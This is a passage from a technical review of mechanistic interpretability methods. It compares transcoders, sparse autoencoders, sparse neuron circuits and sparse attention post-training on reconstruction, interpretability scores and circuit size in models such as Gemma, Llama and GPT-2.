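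The problem appears even with a single neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1)$ and passes its output to a later feature with a weight of 1. On one prompt, feature A contributes 3 and feature B is inactive, so the output is 2. The slope is 1, so the gradient estimate of A's effect is $3\times1=3$. Removing A lowers the output by only 2, because the neuron switches off before A's contribution reaches zero. On another prompt, B contributes −4, and the neuron is off with or without A, so A has no effect. An intervention gives the correct effect for each prompt, but the effect measured on one prompt does not hold for the other.

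Gradients can still produce useful circuits. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes circuits for three image models, built entirely from TopK SAEs on the residual stream of every layer. The researchers first labelled 6,600 features by hand, including detectors for curves at particular angles and for the foreheads of various animals. They then estimated the importance of the connection from feature $u$ to feature $d$ in the next layer as

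$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

Here $m$ is the score of the target class minus the average score over all classes, and $u'$ is the feature's median activation. They kept the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer that most influenced those, and so on back to the first layer. An image consists of hundreds of patches, so they averaged each feature over all patches instead of tracing which patch affected which.

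On 1,500 images, circuits made of features in an image classifier preserved 94% of the class score, averaged over circuit sizes, while circuits made of neurons preserved 61%. The choice of gradient mattered, because with ordinary gradients the feature circuits preserved only 74%. In the circuit for a Granny Smith apple, the early layers have features for the colour green, features for round shapes appear in layer 6, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9.

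A circuit can preserve the score even if its connections are wrong, so the researchers also tested the connections. They switched off a circuit's features in one layer and measured how much the activation of its features in later layers fell. The average drop was 54%, compared with 36% for randomly chosen features, so the method finds real connections but does much worse on this test than on the class score.

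The circuits also helped the researchers find misleading features in an image classifier. For example, ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and the circuit for "freight car" included a graffiti feature. The researchers looked for such features in seven classes, using one image per class, and removed them. The classifier's score for telling the misleading cue from the real object rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while its overall accuracy hardly changed. A method that searches the whole training set reached 0.917.

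None of this required a replacement for an attention layer or MLP. The researchers acknowledge the drawback that the circuits capture what these modules do only indirectly, through gradients.

### Different targets and different inputs

Residual-stream SAEs and transcoders can't be compared directly by reconstruction error, because their FVUs have different denominators: the variance of the whole stream for the SAE and of one MLP's output for the transcoder. Measuring the model's loss after substituting each one's output does not make the comparison fair either, because the SAE's error can damage information from every earlier layer, while the transcoder leaves that information untouched.

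An SAE on the MLP's output has the same target as a transcoder, so their errors are in the same units, but the SAE has the easier task. The same is true of attention-output SAEs compared with Lorsa.

The results also depend on training and architecture. In Gemma 2 2B, MLP-output SAEs preserved the model's loss better than Google DeepMind's plain transcoders did, but less well than skip transcoders did in experiments by Paulo and colleagues.

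### Automated interpretability scores

Paulo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether transcoder features are easier to explain than SAE features. They trained SAEs and skip transcoders on MLPs in four models, and plain transcoders only in the smallest. They trained all of them to match the MLP's output, with no additional loss term. Within each model, they used the same number of features and the same 8 billion tokens for each type.

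A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then read 40 passages that activated a feature, taken from ten bands of activation strength, and wrote an explanation. The same model used the explanation in three tests:

- In detection, it decides which passages activate the feature. Half of them do.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens.
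- In simulation, it predicts the feature's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation with the true activations.

Guessing would score 50% on the first two tests and 0 on the third. With 32 active features, the average scores were:

| Model | Detection: SAE | Detection: skip transcoder | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: skip transcoder | Simulation: SAE | Simulation: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
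| Pythia-160M | 70.2 | 80.9 | 74.6 | 86.4 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 89.5 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7 | 79.4 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Explanations of transcoder features also stayed accurate down to weaker activations. This matters because an explanation based on a feature's strongest examples often fails on its weaker ones.

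Transcoders achieved nearly all of the improvement without the skip connection. On Pythia-160M, plain transcoders scored 78.7 for detection and 85.4 for fuzzing, only slightly below skip transcoders. The skip connection did improve reconstruction. In five of the six layers tested, plain transcoders explained about 2–3 percentage points less variance than the SAEs, and skip transcoders explained 2–12 points more. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) cites this combination of interpretability and accuracy as its reason for focusing on skip transcoders.

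The Gemma results are less convincing because the SAEs explained only 17–22% of the variance, compared with 67–82% for skip transcoders. Either the SAEs were trained badly, or most of the variance lies in directions they missed and that hardly affect the model's predictions, which would explain why the loss rose by only 1–2%. In either case, these SAEs are weak evidence of how well a good SAE on Gemma could perform.

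The higher interpretability scores may have another cause. A feature's activation depends only on its encoder, and the transcoder's encoder takes the MLP's input while the SAE's takes the MLP's output. The input may be easier to relate to the text. Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this difference by using an SAE on the MLP's input, and their human rater found nearly as many interpretable features in the SAE as in the transcoder. Paulo and colleagues didn't include this control, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the training target and how much from the encoder's input. Their recommendation is still reasonable for a researcher choosing between a transcoder and an SAE on MLP outputs, because they compared those two.

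Two further tests showed no consistent advantage. In sparse probing, a simple classifier uses a module's features to identify a property of a text, such as its sentiment or language. Paulo and colleagues found similar scores overall. Skip transcoders scored slightly higher in later layers, but on Gemma the SAEs scored higher in all three layers with results for both.

The other test measures feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words starting with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a "lion" feature is active. SAEs had less absorption than skip transcoders in 11 of 18 layers and more in the other seven, with large differences in both directions. Changing the training target does not seem to fix absorption, and Paulo and colleagues did not expect it to.

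### Written explanations in place of an encoder

An explanation can score high on these tests without capturing everything about when a feature is active. Paulo and Belrose's rewriting experiment was a stricter test, which replaced the features' activations inside the model with predictions from the explanations. They trained a skip transcoder on one MLP of Pythia-160M and an SAE on the residual stream of the same layer, under the same conditions but without a skip connection for the SAE.

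Even with its true activations, the SAE raised the model's loss to roughly that of a checkpoint trained on 10% of the data, compared with 25% for the transcoder. The SAE replaced the entire residual stream, while the transcoder replaced a single MLP, so the higher loss does not make the SAE a worse module.

A smaller Llama model generated the replacement activations. Given a feature's explanation and a passage, it rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token. The transcoder test required 327 million predictions, one for each of 32,768 features on each of 10,000 passages. The SAE test used 1,000 passages.

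The raw predictions were far too high, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled them to give each feature's predicted activations the same distribution as its true ones. If a feature is truly active on one token in a thousand, only the highest 0.1% of its predictions stay above zero. This removes many false alarms but also some correct predictions.

When Paulo and Belrose replaced every feature with its rescaled prediction, the transcoder did about as well as setting the MLP output to zero, and the SAE results were similar. Without rescaling, replacing every feature made the model about as bad as one that had barely begun training. When they replaced only the features with the best explanations, the loss was only slightly lower than if they had set those features to zero, and when they chose features at random, it was higher than if they had zeroed them.

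The detection test makes the explanations look better than this because half of its passages activate the feature, whereas only 32 of the 32,768 features are active on a real token. The transcoders' detection score on Pythia-160M is about 80%. If every explanation were that accurate on both active and inactive cases, predictions based on them would include about 6,500 false positives per token. At 70%, about the SAEs' score, there would be about 9,800.

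### Recovering a known dictionary

A feature can also be easy to explain without being a unit that the original model uses. Nobody has a list of the true features of Pythia or Gemma to check against, so in *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained language models whose MLPs are sparse from the start.

The main model has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to its output on any token, so the output is exactly a sum of at most eight directions from a known list. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. For example, one responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of 100 neurons predicted where they were active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an ordinary model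 with about the same loss.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder for the MLP in the middle layer. Both had 8,192 features and had to match the MLP's output, the SAE from the output itself and the transcoder from the MLP's input. For each true output direction $v_i$, the researchers found the most similar learned direction $r_j$ and averaged the similarities:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\cos(v_i,r_j)$$

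A score of 1 means perfect recovery. They repeated the experiment with other sparsity levels and two other methods. BatchTopK sets the number of active features for a whole batch instead of for each token, and Matryoshka training requires the first part of the dictionary to work on its own as a smaller dictionary. These are the averages over three random seeds:

| Sparsity setting | Error: SAE | Error: transcoder | Recovery: SAE | Recovery: transcoder |
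|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

The transcoder had the highest recovery score in every setting, and the scores hardly varied between seeds. The ratio of the scores understates the difference, because 8,192 random directions in a 256-dimensional space would already score about 0.24. But even the best transcoder scored well below 1, although it had the right number of features and a suitable architecture.

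Korznikov and colleagues attribute the result to the training target. An SAE can reconstruct an output with geometrically convenient directions that the MLP did not use. For example, in the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, if features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, their sum is about 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, which lies between them. An SAE could reconstruct this output perfectly by activating feature 2 alone. A transcoder reads the MLP's input, where it can detect what activated features 1 and 3. To write feature 2 instead, it would have to respond to that particular combination of inputs.

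They also argue that the transcoder had the harder task, because it isn't given the output as input, while the SAE could have learned the correct dictionary. But even with that dictionary, the SAE's encoder must identify which eight of 8,192 directions produced a 256-number vector, using only one linear map and a selection step. The transcoder with eight active features has essentially the same form as the original MLP, so in principle it could copy the MLP exactly. This probably explains why plain transcoders had much lower errors than SAEs here but slightly higher errors in Pythia.

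Korznikov and colleagues reply that the transcoder also won with other sparsity settings, where its form no longer matches the MLP's exactly. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because in every setting each transcoder feature reads one direction and writes one direction, as the MLP's neurons do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that transcoders recover such units better than output SAEs when the units exist. According to the superposition hypothesis, an ordinary dense MLP contains a hidden set of such sparse units, but an experiment on a model built to be sparse cannot settle whether it does.

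### SAEs on attention outputs

The sparse model has ordinary attention layers, so it provides no known units for comparing Lorsa or multitoken transcoders with attention-output SAEs. The evidence for those SAEs is mostly what researchers have learned by using them. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained an SAE for every layer of GPT-2 small and for single layers of two other models.

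Each SAE reads the outputs of all the heads in a layer, placed end to end before the matrix $W_O$ combines them. A feature's direction $d_i$ therefore has one segment $d_{i,k}$ for each head, and the length of the segment shows how strongly head $k$ writes the feature:

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

The researchers measured fidelity by comparing how much the loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the attention output with how much it rises when that output is set to zero. If zeroing raises the loss by 0.05 and the SAE raises it by 0.01, the SAE recovers 80% of the loss caused by zeroing. In layers 1 to 10 of GPT-2 small, the SAEs recovered 76–90% with 15–21 active features, and a human judged 60–97% of the sampled features interpretable. In one layer of the larger Gemma-2B, the SAE recovered 75% with 90 active features, and 66% of the sampled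 features were judged interpretable.

Kissane and colleagues used the head scores to examine all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each head, they looked at the ten features it was most responsible for. These features were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads do more than one job. For example, one head in layer 10 both copies digits and helps complete web addresses. Removing it hurt performance on both tasks more than removing any other head in that layer.

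The SAE features also suggested a difference between two induction heads in layer 5 that had seemed redundant. One mainly responds when at least two successive tokens have occurred before, while the other needs only one. The researchers confirmed this without the SAE by changing real examples so that only one token matched. The first head's average attention to the token that should be copied fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's was still 0.43.

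The researchers' most detailed result concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". An earlier study had found that the model uses some signal about the position of the repeated name, but had not identified the signal. Three SAE features suggested that the signal indicates whether the name first appeared before or after "and". The researchers tested this by replacing the relevant attention outputs with those from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had different names and extra text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model retained 93% of its preference for the correct name. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

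The researchers confirmed these findings in the original model, so the findings do not depend on the SAE being a perfect copy. But the method does not explain why the heads attend where they do. Lorsa scores about as well for interpretability, but it explains only its own attention patterns.

### Where SAEs remain the better choice

SAEs are most clearly useful for studying everything a model represents at a given point. Suppose the residual stream encodes what language a text is in, but the MLP in layer 8 neither uses nor changes this information. A residual-stream SAE needs a feature for the language to reconstruct the stream, while a transcoder for that MLP does not need one to reproduce the MLP's output.

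The same difference matters for removing knowledge or concepts from a model. Paulo and colleagues could not apply standard tests of unlearning and concept erasure to transcoders, because these tests require the features to contain all the information at a position. They think transcoder features may still be useful for steering a model.

They also suggest turning a skip transcoder into a "residual stream transcoder" by adding the identity matrix to its skip connection. Its output would then be $x+f(x)$, an estimate of the whole stream after the MLP, which is comparable to the output of a residual-stream SAE. But the identity matrix copies the earlier contents of the stream without representing them as features, so the transcoder does not provide the same inventory of features as the SAE.

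Paulo and colleagues have a better argument for using transcoders to cover many layers. SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream learn very similar features, because most of the stream passes from one layer to the next unchanged. Training an SAE for every layer therefore repeats much of the work. SAEs on neighbouring MLPs, however, learn different features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of circuits in Qwen-3 models, used per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each.

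Residual-stream SAEs can be better even for circuit analysis when errors would otherwise build up from layer to layer. Kamath and colleagues chose them over multitoken transcoders for this reason.

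## Tests against the original layers made sparse

Transcoders and SAEs describe a layer using units that the layer does not contain. Training them would be unnecessary if researchers could interpret the original neurons or attention edges after removing the weak ones. Recent experiments suggest that this works better than most researchers expected, especially in a model's later MLPs.

### Top-k neurons with learned corrections

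Shabalin and Piotrowski made MLPs sparse by keeping only the $k$ neurons with the largest activations on each token, with $k$ between 32 and 128. Their Gemma, Qwen and Llama models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation $a_i=\sigma(g_i)\,u_i$ can be strongly positive or strongly negative. They count each neuron as two units, because it detects different things in the two cases and writes in opposite directions. When $g_i$ is large, $\sigma(g_i)\approx g_i$, so the activation is roughly $g_iu_i$ and its gradient is roughly $u_ip_i+g_ir_i$, where $p_i$ and $r_i$ are the input directions that $g_i$ and $u_i$ measure. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are similar in size, the gradient points roughly along $r_i+p_i$ when $u_i$ is positive and along $r_i-p_i$ when it is negative, and these two directions are nearly perpendicular. Counted this way, the 10,240 neurons in an MLP of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480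 units, compared with about 262,000 features in the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the same layer.

Pruning alone works badly. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned MLPs had an FVU above 1 and a high KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski then added up to three learned corrections to the pruned output $y$:

- a linear map, which gives $\hat y=W_{\text{recon}}\,y+b$
- a skip connection, which adds $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ from the layer's input
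- a rank-1 term for each neuron, which applies only while that neuron is active.

Neurons with only the linear map had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders across the models tested. Their FVU was higher than the transcoders'. Adding the skip connection narrowed this gap on Gemma 3 4B, and in the appendix's comparison across models it gave neurons a lower FVU than the transcoders. Neither the skip connection nor the rank-1 terms improved the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski name top-1 agreement as another measure of how well a replacement model predicts, but their comparison covers only FVU and KL divergence.

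They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but does not matter for the model's behaviour. The comparison favours neurons because the training loss for the corrections included the KL divergence, while transcoders normally train on reconstruction alone. Lindsey and colleagues also lowered the KL divergence of skip transcoders by fine-tuning them in this way, so a fairer test would fine-tune both.

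The result also depends on which transcoders are used for comparison. For Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski report an FVU of 0.156 and a KL divergence of 4.59 for the low-L0 version of Gemma Scope 2. Their own TopK transcoders, with 64 active features, have an FVU of 0.166 and a KL divergence of 0.77. The two FVUs have slightly different targets, but the KL divergences differ enough that "better than transcoders" can describe very different levels of performance.

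The corrected neurons are also partly learned replacements. With the linear map, neuron $i$ writes $a_i\,W_{\text{recon}}w_i$ instead of $a_i\,w_i$. It still reads the same directions from the residual stream, but training has changed the direction it writes.

### Transcoder features that match single neurons

When Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs from neurons and from transcoder features, they noticed that many nodes in the two graphs looked alike. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 (0.7 in some analyses) with those of the same neuron. In a space of thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors have a similarity close to zero, so matches this close would almost never occur by chance.

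They looked for neuron features in 13 open-source transcoders. These are some of the results two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6:

| Model | Features in the layer | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 262,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
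| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 164,000 | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 32,000 | 13.0% | 38.0% |

The last two columns differ so much because neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other features. This also helps reconcile the result with an older one in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, which reports that a large majority of the features in a sparse autoencoder were spread over many neurons. Most features in the newer transcoders do not match a single neuron either, but the minority that do account for much of the activity.

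The share of neuron features depends on the layer and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, they account for 14–59% of activations on average in the second half of each model, and for more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. In the first half, the range is 10–46%. Neuron features are also less common in the early layers of attribution graphs, where they make up at most a third of the nodes. In the last third of the layers, they make up at least 40% of the nodes for every transcoder tested except one, which has about 38%.

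A neuron feature is usually more selective than its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature is active about a third as often as the neuron it matches. Wider transcoders match more of the neurons. In the same layer, the share of neurons whose output direction matches at least one feature rises from 78% with 32,000 features to 93% with 256,000, but does not rise further with more features.

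One case study concerns addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which other researchers had traced to 28 neurons in a single MLP. Setting those neurons to zero lowers the model's accuracy from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a transcoder for this MLP that write to the same part of the residual stream, and removing all of them lowers accuracy to 31%. Of these features, 63 closely match the output directions of the 28 neurons. Removing only these 63 lowers accuracy to 75%, and removing only the other 24 has no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of training. But removing the 24 along with the 63 lowers accuracy from 75% to 31%, which suggests that the 24 do have an effect, perhaps only once the 63 are gone.

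### Features that match no neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether the remaining features correspond to anything in the original MLP. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian has a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's Jacobian. The neuron features alone score the same, and the other features alone score only about 0.05. So nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with how the MLP responds to small changes comes from features that copy neurons. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, the pruned neurons score higher than the full transcoders, typically by 0.1 to 0.2. This is less surprising because the pruned neurons' Jacobian is made of terms taken directly from the original MLP's.

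Another check is to train the same transcoder from two random starting points, since a feature that reflects the model should appear both times. In TopK transcoders with 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of these matched a neuron. With a million features, 22,000 recurred, and 10,500 of these matched a neuron. The number of recurring features grew much more slowly than width. Features that matched no neuron tended to stay close to their random initial directions, with a median similarity of 0.48, whereas those that matched a neuron moved far from theirs.

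These findings seem to depend on how the transcoder was trained. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred, and at most 13,000 of those could be neuron features. Most of its active features had moved well away from their starting directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these recurring features, although most of the open-source transcoders they studied use JumpReLU. Their claim that only neuron features are stable is therefore well supported for their TopK transcoders but not for transcoders in general.

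### Circuits made of neurons

Another way to avoid a learned replacement is to run the original model and look for a small set of neurons that produces a behaviour. Earlier comparisons had suggested that these neuron circuits need far more units than circuits made of SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that neuron circuits had seemed larger largely because researchers looked at the wrong vectors and used a poor method to rank them.

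They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. For example, the model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". To test a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and measured the preference for the correct verb, $m(C)$. With $m(M)$ for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with all units set to their averages,

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

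If the preference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything averaged and 3.8 with the circuit, faithfulness is $3.3/3.5\approx0.94$. They also averaged the circuit's units and left the rest alone. They call this result completeness, and it should be close to zero because the remaining units should not be able to do the task. This measure is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph.

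The first change was to use each neuron's activation before the down-projection, the matrix that turns activations into the MLP's output. Earlier baselines had used the coordinates of the output. Each neuron has its own nonlinearity, whereas the output coordinates, like those of the residual stream, have no special role. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Arora and colleagues' other change was to rank neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients, the usual method. Integrated gradients estimates a unit's importance by averaging gradients as its activation moves from a baseline to its actual value. This took ten backward passes in their experiments, and the estimates can be noisy in deep models. RelP multiplies a unit's activation (or its difference from the activation on a contrasting prompt) by a gradient from a simplified backward pass. It leaves the forward pass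 unchanged, but on the backward pass it treats the attention weights, the normalisation scale and the sigmoid part of each MLP gate as constants, so one backward pass is enough.

A gated neuron then still multiplies two numbers that depend on the input. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the output is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient gives each a credit of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves gradients at such multiplications so that the credits add up to the output.

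With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, though Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons at every token position. The neuron circuits were about as sparse as those made from SAE features, and the same pattern appeared in two Gemma 2 models. The numerical comparison is with SAEs rather than transcoders, and subject-verb agreement is a simple task built from templates. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders more directly, using replacement scores on 30 prompts. Gemma Scope 2 transcoders scored higher than neurons at 10–100 active units per token, but Shabalin and Piotrowski's own TopK transcoders did not.

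A circuit with few neurons can still be hard to read. When Arora and colleagues also pruned the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into groups similar to those Anthropic's researchers had found in Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

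These results weaken Dunefsky and colleagues' original argument for transcoders, which relied on fixed connections between features. Neurons also read and write along fixed directions, so a neuron's direct effect on each of the two projections in a later gated neuron is its activation times a fixed number, apart from normalisation and attention. To be preferable to neurons, transcoders must have clearer units or need fewer of them.

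### Training a model to use few attention edges

Pruning an ordinary attention layer would not solve the problems of polysemantic heads and functions that involve many heads. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead continued training the model itself so that each head moves information between as few pairs of tokens as possible. They added an on-off gate to every attention edge:

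$$G_{t,s}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(q_t\cdot k_s)\big),\qquad \mathrm{head}_t=\sum_s G_{t,s}\,A_{t,s}\,v_s$$

Here $A_{t,s}$ is the usual attention weight and $v_s$ is the value vector. A closed gate removes the edge completely, which a softmax can't do because it can make a weight very small but never zero. The open edges keep their original weights, so a head that closes all its edges on a token writes nothing there.

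Training minimises the expected number of open edges, subject to a limit $\tau$ on the model's next-token loss:

$$\min_\theta\sum_\ell\mathbb E\big[\lvert G_\ell\rvert\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CE}(\theta)\le\tau$$

An automatically adjusted multiplier shifts the weight in training towards closing edges when the loss is below the limit and towards prediction when it is above. Draye and colleagues also penalised differences between the new model's predictions and the original's, which made training more stable. They updated all the weights of GPT-2, but used low-rank updates for OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

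| Model | Original loss | Limit | Final loss | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

Making every attention layer sparse raised the loss by 0.6% in GPT-2 and 2.1% in OLMo. GPT-2 was trained on sequences of 64 tokens, so an average head kept fewer than ten edges per sequence and produced no output for most tokens. OLMo was trained on sequences of 512 tokens and largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks.

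Circuits were much smaller in the sparse models. On a task that requires copying a letter from an earlier sequence, nine heads accounted for 90% of sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 of the 144 heads in the original. Across the tasks in both models, the sparse versions' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

Having few edges does not by itself explain why a head attends where it does, so Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both the original and the sparse GPT-2 and studied the connections between features. In the sparse version, explaining 90% of a connection took 16 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect from the features for "large" to the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.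 In one of the five heads, features on the final token determined the query, and features for "large" and "opposite" contributed to the key. The transcoders, which are learned replacements for the MLPs, were therefore still useful after attention had become sparse.

### An exact account of a changed model

The sparse model's attention layers have no reconstruction error, because the model's own weights compute the sparse pattern. If a gate is closed, no information passes along that edge. A researcher does not have to check whether a separately trained module imitates the layer correctly, as they would with Lorsa or a multitoken transcoder.

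However, a correct explanation of sparse GPT-2 may be wrong about the original GPT-2. Draye and colleagues take their results to suggest that much of the original attention computation is redundant. The nine heads in the copying circuit could be the essential part of a mechanism that the original spreads over 61 heads, or the training that made the model sparse could have produced a more compact mechanism. Similar losses and benchmark scores do not show which is true. To find out, a researcher would still have to repeat the interventions on the original, as with any replacement model. A developer could avoid this by deploying the sparse model, but would have to accept its higher loss.

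At the other extreme, Arora and colleagues measure the effects of neuron circuits in the unmodified model, so the units are certainly real, but a person may still find them hard to interpret. Top-k neurons with a linear map fall in between because each neuron still detects what it did in the original layer but writes something different.

### The case for learned replacements

The best defense of transcoders is that neurons look clear mainly at their strongest activations. In one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, a language model saw ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had to match a further passage to the right unit. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the model saw only the strongest examples, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activation. Paulo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which SAE features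 scored much higher than neurons on automated interpretability, even when the researchers kept only the most active neurons. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which uses sparse features to study how reasoning training changed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, likewise reports higher scores for those features than for MLP neurons.

Transcoders can also represent specific concepts for which no neuron exists. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the early layers of Gemma 3 4B for units that detect common word pairs, such as "social security". For 75.6% of 1,500 pairs, the strongest example of the best transcoder feature contained the pair, compared with 0% for neurons. This advantage depends on how the transcoder is trained. For Qwen 3 4B, a plain TopK transcoder reached only 2.6%, and a Matryoshka version 21.7%. The advantage may also be smaller in mixture-of-experts models,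 which have many more neurons but use only some of them on each token. Neurons in one such model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, matched 20.1% of the pairs.

On 113 broader classification tasks, single neurons predicted the right category slightly better than single transcoder features in all eight models tested. This is weaker evidence for neurons than it seems, because a unit can predict a concept well without representing it. In the test with word pairs, for example, neurons separated positive from negative examples almost perfectly on average, but the examples that activated them most strongly never contained the pair.

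An example from Gemma 3 4B illustrates how a transcoder might add features that the original model does not use. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder has features that respond only to "red", and combinations of four neurons closely approximate the output directions of two of these features. Such features make the circuit easier to read, but later layers may use the neuron outputs separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain how far the original model represents such features.

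## Toy models that reach the right output by another mechanism

In a toy model, researchers can compare a replacement with a mechanism they already know, whereas they cannot settle whether Gemma uses a separate feature for "red". One toy model shows that a single-layer transcoder can match the outputs it was trained on but compute them by a different mechanism from the model's, and another shows that a CLT can do the same.

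### A memorised point in the absolute-value model

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, uses a layer that returns the absolute value of each coordinate of its input:

$$y_i=|x_i|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A faithful transcoder has two features per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values. Olah trained transcoders on sparse inputs, in which each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. With a tanh-shaped sparsity penalty, the transcoders learned almost exactly these features.

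He then replaced a fraction of the training inputs with a fixed point, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$. The layer does not treat $p$ differently from any other input, but the transcoder learned a feature specifically for it, which adds

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(k\,p^{\top}x-b)$$

to the output, where $k$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The reason is sparsity. On $p$, the faithful solution needs three active features and the new one needs only one. If $p$ makes up a share $r$ of the data, the new feature saves $2r$ active features per input on average, and the value of this saving in the loss is proportional to $\lambda r$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This fits Olah's experiments, in which the product of repetition and sparsity determined whether such "datapoint features" formed.

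For example, the datapoint feature's activation could be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, which is 1 on $p$. The ordinary features for the three coordinates must switch off on $p$, or the output would be too large. The first could become $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.6x_2-0.6x_3)$, and the other two could change in the same way. This transcoder is exact on $p$ and on any input where one of the three coordinates is positive and the other two are zero. On $(1,1,0)$, however, it returns $(0.4,\,0.4,\,0)$ instead of $(1,1,0)$. Such inputs are rare in sparse data, so they hardly affect the average error.

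Olah detected datapoint features by measuring how much better a feature explains $p$ as a whole than any one of its coordinates. If feature $f$ writes the vector $y_f(p)$ on input $p$, and $\hat p$ is $p$ scaled to length 1, the measure is

$$m(f,p)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(y_f(p)\cdot\hat p-\max_{j\le 3}\,y_f(p)_j\Big)$$

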